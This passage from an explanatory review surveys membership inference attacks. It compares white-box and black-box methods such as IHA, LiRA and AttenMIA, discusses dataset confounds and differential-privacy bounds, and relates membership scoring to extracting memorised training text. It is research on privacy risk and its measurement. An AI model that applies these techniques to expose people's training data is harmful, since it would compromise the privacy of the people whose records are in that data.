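|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.97, 0.00 | 4.70, 0.98 | 13.69, 7.52 |
| Digits, odd or even | 0.97, 0.09 | 2.77, 0.63 | 2.61, 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00, 0.10 | 2.98, 0.63 | 4.06, 0.89 |

On the shopping records, an attacker who accepts one false accusation per 1,000 non-members would find about 75 of 1,000 members with IHA and 10 with LiRA. On the two image sets, the two attacks performed similarly. Another white-box attack, based on a record's estimated influence on its own loss, did no better than the plain loss threshold, so using the weights doesn't always improve the result.

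IHA also uses every other record in the training set, which LiRA does not. To check whether this explained IHA's better results, the researchers gave a black-box attack the same records and 100 reference models for each record tested. On a smaller set of shopping records, that attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA, which suggests that access to the weights also helped. But IHA depends heavily on the extra records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 19.1% of members with all of them, 4.2% with 90% of them, and 1.6% with 80%, compared with 2.8% for LiRA.

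Few outsiders know 90% of a training set, so Suri and colleagues present IHA as a tool for auditors. It is also limited to small models, because the full Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. The target model for the shopping records had one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Suri and colleagues do not settle how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the 2019 proof as a reason to study only black-box attacks.

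Another result from the 2019 paper does not need the disputed assumption. If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, adding one record changes the probability of any final weights by a factor of at most e^ε. By Bayes' rule, even a white-box attacker can then raise the estimated probability of membership by at most ε/4. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 52.5%. Differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images gives no such guarantee, but it cut the accuracy of the loss attack on an ImageNet classifier from 90.4% to 68.0%.

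### Language models and the problem of dates

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive white-box result on a language model in *AttenMIA*. They measured how sharply each part of the attention mechanism focuses on particular tokens, how this focus changes from layer to layer, and how far it shifts when they delete or replace tokens. A classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.996 on Llama-2-13B and found 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

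AttenMIA was tested on WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia text from before 2017 and whose non-members date from after 2023. A classifier can separate the two by topic and style. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers scored well on such sets without querying the model. The AttenMIA result therefore can't show how much of the signal comes from memorization and how much comes from differences between older and newer text.

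Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, which compares training text with held-out text from the same collection. On its GitHub portion, their attention measurements separated the two groups better than output-based scores did. This is better evidence that internal access helps, but they reported the best result from many attention heads, while each other method had a single score. The best of many measurements is likely to show some separation by chance.

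Hidden states have predicted membership poorly on fairer tests. Braun describes an earlier probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, with an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. On models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, with members and non-members from the same dataset, its AUC was 0.540 for questions seen once and 0.519 for questions seen twice.

Braun then designed a stricter probe, which subtracts an estimate of what the text alone would reveal. With this probe, Braun found no sign of membership in four well-matched comparisons on Pythia models or in the deliberately contaminated models. One result at first seemed to have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, but this rose to 7% after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction. The study does not settle whether hidden states contain a usable sign of familiarity.

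Researchers are still searching gradients for signs that a record was in the training data. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) computes gradients for many parts of a language model, summarises each gradient matrix in eight numbers and trains a small classifier on those numbers. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) examines how the model's internal features shift after a gradient update. Such methods need the same checks on dates and style as the attention measurements.

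### Strong attacks on well-matched text

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, removed the date problem by training their own models. They split a large sample of web text at random, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. They trained over 4,000 reference models and ran LiRA, using only the loss, on target models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

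With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model that made one pass through the standard amount of text for its size, about 20 tokens per parameter. It was highest at 85 million parameters (0.699) and was 0.553 for the largest model. Training on a different amount of text could make the attack stronger. A model with 140 million parameters that trained on about 1 million texts, instead of the standard 7 million, had an AUC of 0.753. The AUC for a model of the same size rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through all 7 million texts. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for weaker attacks that need less compute. That is reasonable for attacks that use the loss, but the experiment did not test what gradients or hidden states might add.

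*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests larger models whose training data is public. It matches members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, and it excludes non-members that share too many 13-token sequences with the training data. A classifier that saw only the words scored 0.50, exactly chance.

Across models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, the best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Most of the attacks used only the model's outputs. Zlib, one of two attacks that tied for best, adjusts the model's loss for how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. This takes little compute and helps account for records that are easy to predict. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the training and non-training records, the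 AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, far more than the gap between most competing methods.

Attackers may not need probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model the start of a document, generates many continuations and measures how much of the real text they contain. On existing benchmarks, this method matched or beat leading white-box attacks. So far, there is no convincing evidence that internal access to language models gives a large advantage when members and non-members are well matched.

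### Membership and memorised text

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to make the model produce training text they don't already have. Recovering a current user's prompt from a cache is a different attack, because the prompt need never have been in the training data. Attackers can combine extraction with membership inference by generating a large amount of text and using a membership score to pick out the passages most likely to be memorised. Zaree and colleagues report that their attention-based score improved extraction when used this way.

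An attacker who can tell that a text was in the training set can't necessarily extract it from the model. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, rated most likely to be in the training set of their 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most easily extracted member, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.
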